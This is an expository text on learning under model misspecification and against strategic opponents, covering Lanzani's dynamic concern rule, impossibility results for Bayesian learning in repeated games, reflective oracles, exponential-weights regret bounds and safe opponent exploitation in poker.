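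In the version of their criterion based on KL divergence, an unstructured model pays a penalty that depends on its distance from the nearest structured one:

min over p of [E_p(u) + (1/λ) × min over q in the class of KL(p‖q)]

Swapping the two minimisations shows that this is the lowest value that V_λ takes across the structured models. As λ goes to zero, the fear of misspecification disappears, but the learner still plans for the worst of its structured models.

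The learner can instead average V_λ over the structured models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Suppose the class contains two models. The first gives the guess a 0.75 chance of being right and has posterior probability 0.9, and the second gives it a 0.25 chance and has posterior probability 0.1. With λ = 1, betting is worth 0.05 under the first model and −0.76 under the second. The cautious criterion gives −0.76 however small the second model's probability is, as long as that model stays in the class. The average is −0.03, so this learner also declines to bet, but it would bet with a little more evidence for the first model. Other approaches learn which distributions to include in the set.

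### Letting the evidence set the concern

With a fixed λ, the learner is as worried after a million accurate predictions as it was at the start. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses the averaged criterion and sets λ according to how well the models have explained the past:

λ_t = (1/(c × t)) × log[best likelihood among the alternatives / best likelihood in the class]

The alternatives are a broad set of unstructured models that includes the class, t is the number of observations, and c is a positive constant. The logarithm measures how much better the alternatives fit the data than the class does. Dividing by t gives the class's shortfall per observation, which approaches the KL divergence of the best-fitting hypothesis from the truth as t grows. If the class contains the truth, λ therefore tends to zero.

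The learner has a single λ for the whole class. Lanzani argues that a separate λ for each hypothesis would count the same evidence twice, because Bayes' rule already gives less weight to hypotheses that fit badly.

Lanzani evaluates such rules by two standards. A rule is ε-safe if the learner's long-run average payoff is at most ε below the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee whatever the outcome. It is ε-consistent if, whenever some hypothesis is close enough to the truth, the average payoff is at most ε below that of the best action.

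A Bayesian who trusts the hypothesis class can fail the first standard. In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner's class contains only two probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. The learner can bet on either side or sit out. Because 0.4 fits the data better, the learner ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss.

With Lanzani's rule, λ approaches 0.081/c in this example, where 0.081 is the KL divergence of the hypothesis 0.4 from the truth. Under that hypothesis, a bet on tails wins 60% of the time, but its value is negative once λ exceeds log 1.5 (about 0.41). So the learner doesn't bet if c is below 0.2. If the probability of heads is in fact 0.4, λ tends to zero and the learner bets on tails, earning 0.2 per toss on average.

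Lanzani proves that for every ε and every decision problem that meets certain conditions, some c makes the rule both ε-safe and ε-consistent. One condition is that the same hypothesis fits best whatever action the learner takes. The right c depends on the payoffs and on ε. Lanzani also proves that rules whose concern grows much faster or slower than the average shortfall cannot always be both ε-safe and ε-consistent. This result identifies a rate of adjustment, not an exact formula.

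The definition of safety covers only single actions, not random choices between them. In the original guessing game, either guess can lose, so the safe payoff is −1 and every rule meets the standard. The standard becomes useful if the list of actions includes sitting out or tossing a fair coin, since each guarantees an expected payoff of 0.

The condition on best fit excludes problems in which the safe action teaches the learner nothing. In another of Lanzani's examples, a gamble costs 0.1 and pays either 1 or −1. Under one hypothesis, it pays 1 with probability 0.9, and under the other, it pays −1 with probability 0.9. A learner that finds them equally likely expects to lose 0.1, so it never gambles and never learns which is true. If the first hypothesis is true, the learner gives up 0.7 per round even though its hypothesis class contains the truth. Lanzani's learner considers only the current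 round, and a sufficiently patient learner would experiment.

### Lenient and demanding learners

Lanzani calls a learner that uses this rule statistically sophisticated, and compares it with two other types. One is the lenient learner, which attributes too much of the misfit to chance, so its concern eventually becomes negligible compared with the average shortfall. If its class is wrong and its behaviour settles down, it ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, like a Bayesian with no concern. In the coin example it loses 0.2 per toss.

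A demanding learner, such as one that divides the log-likelihood ratio by √t instead of ct, overreacts to small discrepancies. If its class is even slightly wrong, its concern grows without limit. If its behaviour settles down, it chooses the action with the best worst case across all the distributions that its models do not rule out. With the class {0.9, 0.4} and a coin that lands heads 91% of the time, this learner would stop betting after about 15 million tosses and then give up 0.82 per toss because its best hypothesis was wrong by one percentage point.

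If the sophisticated learner settles on an action a, that action has the highest robust value under the hypotheses that fit best when the learner takes it, with

λ = (smallest KL divergence from the truth under a) / c

This extra caution reduces some errors. With a progressive income tax, for example, workers who mistake their average tax rate for the rate on the next dollar work more than they should. A worker who is concerned that this simplified model is wrong relies on it less after getting tax bills it can't explain, and so works less. Lanzani cites a study in which about 40% of people held beliefs consistent with this mistake, but 20% fewer acted on them. That fits the theory, though people may just respond weakly to their beliefs about tax.

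Caution can also make an error worse. Lanzani considers a buyer who does not realise that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices. The buyer already bids too little, and concern that the model is wrong makes a bid of zero more attractive because its result is certain.

### Cycles of caution and boldness

The sophisticated learner's behaviour may never settle. Suppose its only hypothesis is that each bet wins with probability 0.75, but the true probability is 0.45. Sitting out produces no evidence against the model, so if the learner sits out for long enough, its average shortfall falls and it starts betting again. The bets then go worse than the model predicts, so its concern rises and it stops.

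Lanzani proves that if the share of time spent on each action converges, the learner's concern must reflect the average misfit over all those actions, and every action in the mixture must be optimal at that level of concern. Here the learner is indifferent between betting and sitting out at λ = log 3, and the KL divergence for a bet is 0.204. With c = 0.05, the share of rounds in which it bets is therefore

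0.05 × log 3 / 0.204 ≈ 0.27

Each bet loses 0.1 on average, so the learner loses about 0.027 per round. A smaller c would reduce this loss.

The concern also rises when the model is too pessimistic. If bets won 90% of the time, the divergence would be 0.072, and the learner would sit out about a quarter of the rounds despite winning far more often than expected.

Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank chooses between a conservative and an aggressive policy, and its model omits the extra variability of inflation under the aggressive one. During conservative periods the model fits well, so the bank gains confidence in it and switches to the aggressive policy. The model then fits badly, and the bank switches back. If c is small enough, neither policy can last forever.

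Lanzani argues that the learner may not notice such a cycle and break it, because the timing is random and the learner usually becomes almost indifferent between the actions, which leaves it little reason to try. But an opponent who can predict the learner's confidence may have a good reason to exploit the cycle.

### When the outcomes come from an opponent

Lanzani's theorems assume that the distribution of outcomes depends only on the current action. An opponent who always mismatches the current guess fits this assumption, since heads always leads to tails and tails to heads. The theorems also require that every outcome the models allow can actually occur, so strictly they would not cover this opponent, but they would cover one who mismatches 99% of the time. Against such an opponent, whether the learner's concern rises depends on which alternatives it compares its class with.

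For example, if a correct guess pays 1.2 instead of 1, betting on a fair coin earns 0.1 on average. With the class {0.25, 0.5, 0.75}, the opponent's moves again alternate between tails and heads. If the alternatives are all coins with a fixed bias, none fits these moves much better than the fair coin, so λ tends to zero. With c = 0.05, the learner starts betting every round within ten rounds and loses every bet.

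If the alternatives also let the opponent's move depend on the learner's guess, one of them predicts every mismatch perfectly. The shortfall then averages log 2 per round in which the learner bets, and the resulting concern limits betting to about 1% of rounds. Lanzani's theorem requires the alternatives to include the true process, so the first version doesn't meet its conditions. With finitely many outcomes, the natural choice is to allow every distribution for every action, which prevents this failure.

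The opponent can still break the main assumption by changing its behaviour over time. In a simple case, our own calculation shows that the learner remains safe. Suppose again that its only hypothesis is that each bet wins with probability 0.75, that the alternatives are all other win rates, and that sitting out pays 0. The floor at λ = log 3 holds for any distribution, including the record of wins and losses so far. Multiplying it by the number of bets gives

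total payoff ≥ −(log-likelihood ratio) / log 3

The learner bets only while the log-likelihood ratio is at most c × t × log 3. Its total loss after t rounds therefore never exceeds c × t + 1, where the 1 allows for the latest bet. This bound holds against any opponent, as does the earlier bound for a learner that tests its own losses.

This safety guarantee applies to the learner's average payoff since the start of the game, so it still allows long runs of losses. Suppose the learner bets for 10,000 rounds against an opponent who lets it win 75% of the time, and then the opponent starts to mismatch every guess. With c = 0.05, the learner loses about 2,500 bets in a row before it first sits out. By then, its winnings have fallen from 5,000 to about 2,500.

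## What can a learner guarantee against an opponent who knows its method?

An obvious defence against a strategic agent is to add it to the hypothesis class. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this works if all the players can do it at once. In their setting, players repeat a known game forever and see each other's moves. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. If every prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

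The first half of this result follows from a short calculation. Suppose the learner gives the opponent's actual strategy a prior probability of w. The probability that the learner gives to any sequence of moves is then at least w times the true probability, so over the whole game

learner's total log-loss ≤ log-loss of the true strategy + log(1/w)

Even if w is one in a million, the excess never goes above 13.8, so the learner can't keep making bad predictions. In the guessing game, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins, so two such players would roughly break even.

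### Why the best response leaves the class

It is much harder to find a class that works for both players. Suppose each player in the guessing game thinks that the other always picks heads, always picks tails, or tosses a fair coin. One optimal plan for the learner is to guess anything in round one and then stick to whichever side the opponent picked first. Similarly, the opponent can pick anything in round one and then stick to the opposite of the learner's first guess. Neither plan is among the three strategies. If both players follow these plans, one of them wins every round from the second onwards. After round two, the loser has seen the other player pick both sides, so it is certain that it faces a fair coin. It stays certain however many more rounds it loses, and every choice seems equally good to it.

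The example comes from the economist John Nachbar. Adding the two plans to the class would not help, because the best response to a larger class is more complicated still. In outline, the general argument is:

1. For any deterministic strategy s, there is an opposing strategy s′ that wins every round, by computing what s will do and picking the other side.
2. If s is a best response to the learner's beliefs, those beliefs must give s′ so little weight that the learner could never learn to predict it.
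3. But s′ is only a trivial variation on s, so a class broad enough to contain s for one player should contain s′ for the other.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, made this precise for classes of strategies he called neutral. Such a class doesn't depend on the payoffs and treats the players alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains simple variants, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped. If it contains a randomising strategy, it also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising one might take. In the guessing game, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs over a neutral class let both players learn to predict every strategy in the class and also find a best response inside it.

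A class of all possible strategies would contain every best response, but no learner could learn to predict every strategy in it. For any prediction rule, some opponent always takes the action the rule considers least likely, so the rule's probabilities are wrong by at least one half in every round.

Randomising doesn't help a Bayesian player either. A random choice is a best response only if every action it might select is also a best response, so some deterministic strategy would be just as good, and the argument applies to that strategy. Nachbar accepts that a player can often avoid doing badly by randomising, but points out that this is not the same as optimising.

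Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. With this weaker requirement, learning and optimising are compatible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where the players want to match each other, but this result is little help to a learner whose opponent wants it to fail.

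### Players with private payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a result that makes no assumption about the players' hypothesis classes. They imagine two people playing the guessing game for snacks. One player wins an ice cream if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. The other wins a coke or a bag of chips if the pennies differ. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

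A rational player randomises only if both actions have the same expected value. At any point in the game, only finitely many histories are possible, so a player could have reached only finitely many predictions. If tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that one of those predictions makes the two actions equal in expected value is zero. Each player therefore chooses heads or tails without randomising. If both could predict each other's choices, the one about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

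This version of the argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to patient players, with any priors and any learning rule based on observed actions. Their proof starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, and adds small random changes to the payoffs. With probability one, some player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

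An outside observer might still see regular behaviour. In fictitious play, for example, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and responds accordingly. In the guessing game, the frequencies converge to half heads and half tails, although neither player is randomising. The theorem therefore rules out accurate prediction, but not good average payoffs.

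### Adding the countering opponent to the class

An earlier section described a learner that added the hypothesis that the opponent was countering its old program. Suppose it instead adds the hypothesis that the opponent is countering its current program. To work out what this hypothesis predicts, the learner has to compute its own next guess and reverse it. But the learner guesses whichever side it considers more probable, so once this hypothesis has most of the weight, it has to guess heads if it guesses tails and tails if it guesses heads, which no deterministic program can do.

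Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), avoid the contradiction by randomising. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program, an input and a threshold p, and outputs yes or no to whether the program outputs heads with probability above p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The answer is always yes if the probability is above p and always no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

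Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output heads than tails, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes half of the time. The program then outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. For the same reason, a learner that uses the oracle to predict the opponent that counters its guesses ends up tossing a fair coin. The opponent can't foresee the learner's guess by consulting the oracle too, because each query gets a fresh random answer.

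Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* why ordinary oracles don't solve the problem. An oracle powerful enough to compute the best predictor for one class also creates a larger class, whose own best predictor is again outside it. With a reflective oracle, the class contains its own best predictor. If the shortest description of a hypothesis has K bits, the predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most K log 2, or about 69 when K is 100.

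In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied the idea to players in an unknown game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues completed the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. Their class contains every computable strategy and best responses to a very wide range of priors over the class. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, their play comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium. Players who don't know the game also approach best responses to each other if they use a form of Thompson sampling.

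Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the construction because the class is not neutral. It includes a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find what the t-th program on a list would do, and then does the opposite. The list includes every deterministic strategy in the class, so each of them takes an action in some round that this strategy would never take. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because the class is countable, so payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle's answers can be set to make two actions exactly equal in value.

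No program can fully implement a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answers. But nobody can tell from the program how close the current approximation is, so a player would not know when to stop computing and move. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026), which applies the countering argument to trading, notes that ordinary randomisation can't replace a reflective oracle, because it doesn't make it possible to predict every program exactly.

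Wyeth and colleagues also concede that the need for a shared oracle is hard to justify, except perhaps among cooperating agents or parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a similar oracle, which answers questions about the learner's own predictions. Kosoy and Pathak still regard the grain of truth problem as open. Even with a shared oracle, the convergence theorems don't bound the learner's losses before play converges.

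### Exponential weights

A learner can instead give up on predicting the opponent and aim only to do about as well as its best single action. The standard method is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights. Before each round, the learner gives every action a the weight

weight of a ∝ exp(η × total payoff that a would have earned so far)

and then chooses an action at random, using the weights as probabilities.

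This has the same form as a tempered posterior with equal priors, but actions replace hypotheses and total payoff replaces log-likelihood. In the guessing game, after H heads and T tails, the log-odds of guessing heads are 2η(H − T). For the class {0.25, 0.75}, the tempered posterior's log-odds in favor of 0.75 were η(H − T) log 3. The two learners therefore have the same weights after every round if the tempered learner's η is 2/log 3 (about 1.8) times the other's.

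The tempered learner lost all 100 rounds because it always guessed the side with more weight. With exponential weights and a small η, a learner guesses heads with probability close to 1/2 unless one side has a clear lead, so an opponent who knows the program gains little from knowing which guess is more likely.

The proof of the regret bound has three steps. Suppose there are N actions with payoffs between −1 and 1, and let A be the average of exp(η × total payoff) over the actions.

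1. In each round, A grows by the expected value of exp(ηu), where u is the payoff of the learner's random choice. By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most exp(η × expected payoff + η²/2).
2. After n rounds, log A is therefore at most η × (learner's total expected payoff) + η²n/2.
3. A is also at least 1/N times the best action's term, so log A is at least η × (best action's total) − log N.

Combining the last two steps gives

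expected regret ≤ (log N)/η + ηn/2

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(2 log N / n), where it equals √(2n log N). For two guesses and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0118 and the regret is at most 118, or 0.012 per round. If n isn't known in advance, the learner can lower η as the game goes on, but the bound is then somewhat larger.

The proof assumes only that the opponent can't see the learner's current random choice, so it gives a safety guarantee. In the guessing game, the payoffs of heads and tails cancel in every round, so the better fixed guess never has a total below 0, and the learner's expected total loss is at most 118. The predictable learner that tested its own losses had a bound of about 245 over the same number of rounds. In any game of this kind, some fixed action earns at least the maximin value on average against whatever the opponent did, so the learner's expected average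 payoff falls short of that value by at most √(2 log N / n).

The table shows how the learner performs at different learning rates over 10,000 rounds. The countering opponent now picks the side the learner is less likely to guess.

| Learning rate η | Expected loss to the countering opponent | Expected shortfall if the opponent always picks heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fair coin) | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 694 |
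| 0.0118 | 59 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 498 | 7 |
| 1 | 3,808 | 1 |

With η = 0.0118, no opponent can win more than about 59 on average, half the general bound. Against an opponent who always picks heads, the learner wins all but 59 of a possible 10,000. Randomising with a large η is much less safe because the learner becomes nearly predictable whenever one side is ahead.

These figures are averages, and luck typically moves the total by up to 100 in either direction when the guesses are close to fair coin tosses. The guarantee fails if the opponent can predict the learner's random numbers, for example by obtaining the seed of the generator. It also requires the learner to know what every action would have earned. If the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose, it needs a variant such as EXP3, whose regret grows faster with the number of actions.

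Memory can be a problem too, since the learner keeps a total for each of the N actions. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) proves that, against an opponent that adapts, keeping regret below a small fraction ε of the rounds requires a number of bits that grows at least like (log N)/ε, up to a limit proportional to N. As ε falls towards zero, the memory required becomes proportional to N.

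### When low regret is the wrong target

Low regret is a poor standard in some games because ordinary regret takes the opponent's moves as given. Suppose a learner and an opponent repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move.

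In any single round, defecting earns more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. A learner with low ordinary regret therefore defects almost always and earns about 1 per round. Always cooperating would earn 3, so the learner's policy regret, which takes the opponent's reactions into account, is about 2 per round. A learner that always cooperates has almost no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 2 per round, because the opponent then cooperates too and defecting against those same moves would have earned 5.

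*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that, against some opponents, keeping one kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The two kinds of regret are the same if the opponent is oblivious, as *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) notes.

If the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions, the learner can aim for low policy regret directly. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks longer than m and play the same action throughout each block. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent is responding only to that action. An ordinary low-regret algorithm can choose the action for each block, but it learns more slowly because it chooses only once per block.

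No such method works against every opponent with unlimited memory. An opponent could reward the learner forever if the learner's first move is heads and punish it forever if that move is tails, or the reverse, and the learner can't know which in advance. Irreversible harm creates the same difficulty. The safety guarantee of exponential weights still holds against such an opponent, but it ensures only the maximin value, which may be far below what the right first move would have earned.

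### Steering a no-regret learner

A strategic agent may care more about its own gain than about the learner's loss. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what such an agent can gain with its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by publicly committing to a mixture of actions and letting the learner respond. This value is never lower than the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. Under mild conditions, the agent can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing almost the mixture it would have committed to in every round, so that the learner adapts to it.

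It can sometimes do better by changing its behaviour midway. In the following game, the opponent's payoff comes first and the learner's second.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent: Up | 0, 0.1 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent: Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. It would like to play Down against Right, but a learner who expected Down would choose Middle. Suppose the opponent plays Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000. During the first half, exponential weights gradually settles on Left, which reaches a total of 500, while Middle falls to −5,000. In the second half, Left loses its lead after 500 rounds. Right then leads with a total of 0, and Middle needs the rest of the game to catch up. The learner therefore plays Right in most of the remaining rounds, and the opponent gets 2 each time. With the learning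 rate that suits 10,000 rounds, the opponent averages about 0.8 per round over the whole game.

The learner's guarantee still holds, because the learner finishes at about −28 and no fixed action would have earned more than 0. But it kept playing Right while the opponent was playing Down. If it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned about 4,000 more.

Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing the learner with versions of itself that replace each action with another throughout the game. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can get appreciably more than its Stackelberg value on average from a learner with low swap regret, and a general method converts no-regret algorithms into ones that also have low swap regret. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game, and the guessing game meets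 both conditions. In a constant-sum game, whatever the opponent gains the learner loses, so the learner's guarantee also limits the opponent.

Several learners can be harder for an opponent to steer than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the opponent earns less than its Stackelberg value.

### When actions have lasting effects

Exponential weights requires the learner to see what every action would have earned. With a million actions, its bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 after about 2,800 rounds. If the learner sees only the results of its own choices, regret can grow with the square root of the number of actions instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. Ignoring constants, the learner would then need about 100 million rounds for the same guarantee.

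Reinforcement learning adds the problem that one decision affects which later decisions are available. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one of the roughly one million sequences succeeds. To match the best sequence without assuming anything about the task, a learner needs about half a million attempts on average before its first success. If it had 100 hypotheses about which sequence succeeds, and one was true, it would need at most 100 attempts.

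In such problems, a true hypothesis makes learning fast. Kosoy and Pathak study robust bandits as an alternative to agnostic guarantees. In this setting, a hypothesis describes only part of the environment, and the learner competes with a lower benchmark.

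## How can a player use an opponent model that may be wrong?

A poker player who has watched an opponent for thousands of hands has a useful, if imperfect, model of how that opponent plays. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the player could ignore the model and follow a Nash equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least the maximin value against any opponent but may forgo most of the possible winnings. A best response to the model would collect those winnings if the model is right, but might lose heavily if it is wrong.

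Suppose the player in the guessing game believes that the opponent picks heads with probability 0.75, and guesses heads with probability 1/2 + x. If the model is right, the player earns x per round on average. If the opponent always picks tails, the player loses 2x per round on average, which is the strategy's exploitability. A player who will risk only 0.1 per round can choose x = 0.05 and will earn 0.05 per round on average if the model is right.

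In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. They were considering opponents too complex for the player's hypothesis class to include.

### How brittle is a best response?

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

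The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other six programs. An approximate equilibrium strategy beat A60 by 93, but all six responses designed for the other programs lost to it.

A model can be wrong because the player has seen too few hands or because the opponent has changed its play. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, add that the opponent may have deliberately created a false impression to exploit the player's response. They also show that small errors in the model reduce the player's winnings only slightly. If the opponent in the guessing game picks heads 70% of the time instead of 75%, a player who always guesses heads still earns 0.4 per round instead of 0.5. They therefore think planning for the worst possible opponent is too conservative when the player is fairly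 confident in its model. That is reasonable if the opponent isn't trying to mislead the player, but a deceptive opponent's play can differ from the model by any amount.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player imagines an opponent who must follow the model with probability p and can do anything the rest of the time. The player then computes an equilibrium strategy for this modified game. With p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

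For any p above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. To see why, let s be the restricted Nash response, ε its exploitability and v the maximin value. When the imagined opponent is free, it does whatever hurts s most, so s earns

p × (payoff of s against the model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε)

Any other ε-safe strategy earns at least v − ε against the free part. If it also earned more than s against the model, it would do better than s against the imagined opponent as a whole. But s is a best response to that opponent, so no ε-safe strategy can earn more than s against the model.

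The same expression gives a limit on the risk. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least v against the imagined opponent, so s must too. Rearranging,

ε ≤ p/(1 − p) × (gain over v if the model is right)

With p = 1/2, for example, the player never risks more per round than it would gain from a correct model.

In the guessing game, the player's expected payoff against the imagined opponent is px − 2(1 − p)x, or (3p − 2)x. The restricted Nash response is therefore a fair coin if p is below 2/3 and "always heads" if p is above it. The choice is all or nothing because each unit of gain brings the same two units of risk.

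Poker offers better trade-offs, because a player makes many different decisions and can exploit some of the opponent's mistakes without becoming much more exploitable itself. Johanson and colleagues found that a player could give up a little of its gain against the model and become far less exploitable. When they set p so that exploitability was about 100, the response to A60 won 582 from A60 instead of 2,170, but its average over all the programs rose from −142 to 78. The approximate equilibrium strategy averaged 56, and the other six restricted responses averaged between 43 and 59. So the restricted responses gained mainly when they played the opponent in the model, and they lost little when they faced a different one.

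### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm studied whether a player could exploit an opponent without ever risking the maximin value. They first conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved the conjecture in 2015. Jeary and Turrini (2023) restate the condition for safe exploitation in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player. A player using that equilibrium strategy then earns more than the maximin value and can risk the surplus later.

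The player keeps a credit k, which starts at zero and changes after each round:

new k = old k + (expected payoff of the player's strategy against the opponent's move) − v

In each round, the player may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most its current credit, k, so the credit never becomes negative. Since k is the total expected surplus so far, the player's expected total is never below v times the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. Luck in the player's own random choices doesn't count towards the credit.

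The opponent can't give any gifts in the guessing game, because every move is a best response to tossing a fair coin, the player's only equilibrium strategy. Under this rule, the player would therefore toss a fair coin forever, even against an opponent who always picks heads.

Suppose we give the opponent a third move, "concede", which gives the player a payoff of 1 whatever the player guesses. The maximin value is still 0, but one concession gives the player a credit of 1. The player can then guess heads with certainty in one round, or guess heads 55% of the time for at least ten rounds. If the opponent conceded as bait, it can win back only what it gave away.

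McCracken and Bowling's earlier algorithm uses almost the same credit rule but adds a small allowance each round, so the player can start exploiting before it receives a gift. In the guessing game, their suggested allowance is 1/t in round t. The total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of the allowances, which is about 9.8 after 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights could lose about 59 over the same period, but it guarantees low regret, while the winnings of McCracken and Bowling's algorithm depend on its model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) uses regret minimisation to exploit weak play with almost no expected risk.

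McCracken and Bowling tested their algorithm by adding it to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, all of which modelled their opponents. It significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and did not significantly lower any. As expected, weaker programs benefited most, because they mispredicted their opponents more often.

### Refining part of a large game

Recomputing a strategy for the whole game whenever the model changes is too slow in large games. Poker programs therefore compute a rough strategy (a blueprint) in advance and improve it during play for the part of the game they have reached (a subgame). But hidden information makes this risky. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that the best strategy in one subgame may depend on what would happen in others that the players never reached. For example, if a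 player refines its strategy on the assumption that its opponent raises only with strong hands, the opponent can start raising with weak ones.

Safe subgame methods prevent this by requiring that the opponent do no better against the refined strategy than against the blueprint, whichever hand it holds. The opponent then gains nothing by changing which hands it brings into the subgame.

*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu et al., 2022) weakens this requirement so that the player can exploit a model. The player maximises a weighted average of the improvement expected under the model, with weight α, and the worst-case improvement. The bound on the player's exploitability gets weaker as the modelled distribution of the opponent's hands moves away from equilibrium. With α = 0.3, there is no bound if the model gives some hand more than about 2.2 times its equilibrium probability.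 The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model describes an opponent far from equilibrium, who may be the most worth exploiting.

In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the model only to choose among strategies that meet the safety requirement. They prove that the refined strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint, however wrong the model is. In experiments with Leduc hold'em (a tiny version of poker) and the larger Flop hold'em, this strategy was less exploitable than the blueprint at every level of model error tested. A real-time version of the restricted Nash response earned more in Leduc when the model was nearly right, but did much worse as the errors grew.

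This standard is weaker than protecting the maximin value, because the blueprint may itself be exploitable. Ge and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player whose blueprint is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The player loses 0.25 per round on average against an opponent who always picks scissors. If the player swaps the probabilities of rock and paper, they gain 0.25 per round instead and are no more exploitable than before. Jeary and Turrini similarly adapt the gift rule by replacing the maximin value with the worst-case payoff of the player's initial strategy, so that a player who can't compute an exact equilibrium can still use the rule.

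### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang make the safety check a separate step, after the player has used its model to build a strategy. Their method works as follows:

1. After each hand, add the opponent's actions to counts for groups of similar situations. In Leduc hold'em there are 12 groups, based on the opponent's card or hand strength and whether it faces a raise, with 30 action frequencies in total.
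2. For each frequency, compute a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often the player checks it. The chance that any interval ever misses the true frequency of a fixed opponent is at most 5%, under some simplifying assumptions about the data. In the main experiments, the player acts on a deviation only if the whole interval lies more than 0.1 from the equilibrium frequency.
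3. Build a conservative model from the smallest deviation that each interval allows. If an equilibrium player would fold 20% of the time and the interval runs from 35% to 55%, the model raises the probability of folding by 15 percentage points. In groups with no confirmed deviation, the model follows the equilibrium.
4. Compute a restricted response in which the opponent follows the model with probability p at each decision, and is otherwise free.
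5. Find the most damaging reply to the complete strategy by searching the whole game tree. Play the strategy only if its exploitability is within a budget chosen in advance.

The player repeats steps 2 to 5 at a few checkpoints. Each time, it raises p by at most two steps on a fixed scale, lowers p if the strategy exceeds the budget, and returns to equilibrium play if it can't confirm any deviation.

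The exploitability found in step 5 is the strategy's certificate, B. By definition,

expected payoff in any hand ≥ v − B ≥ v − budget

This safety guarantee holds against every opponent, even one who knows the player's strategy and everything the player has recorded, but not the outcomes of the player's private random choices. The player can calculate B from the rules of the game and its own strategy, without using the opponent model. A bad model can therefore reduce the player's gain by leading it to choose an unprofitable strategy, but it can't push the expected loss above the budget.

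By contrast, the method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* is only probably safe, because it relies on a set of possible strategies that contains the opponent's actual strategy with high probability. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also sets a floor on the worst-case payoff of every strategy, including those the player uses to gather information.

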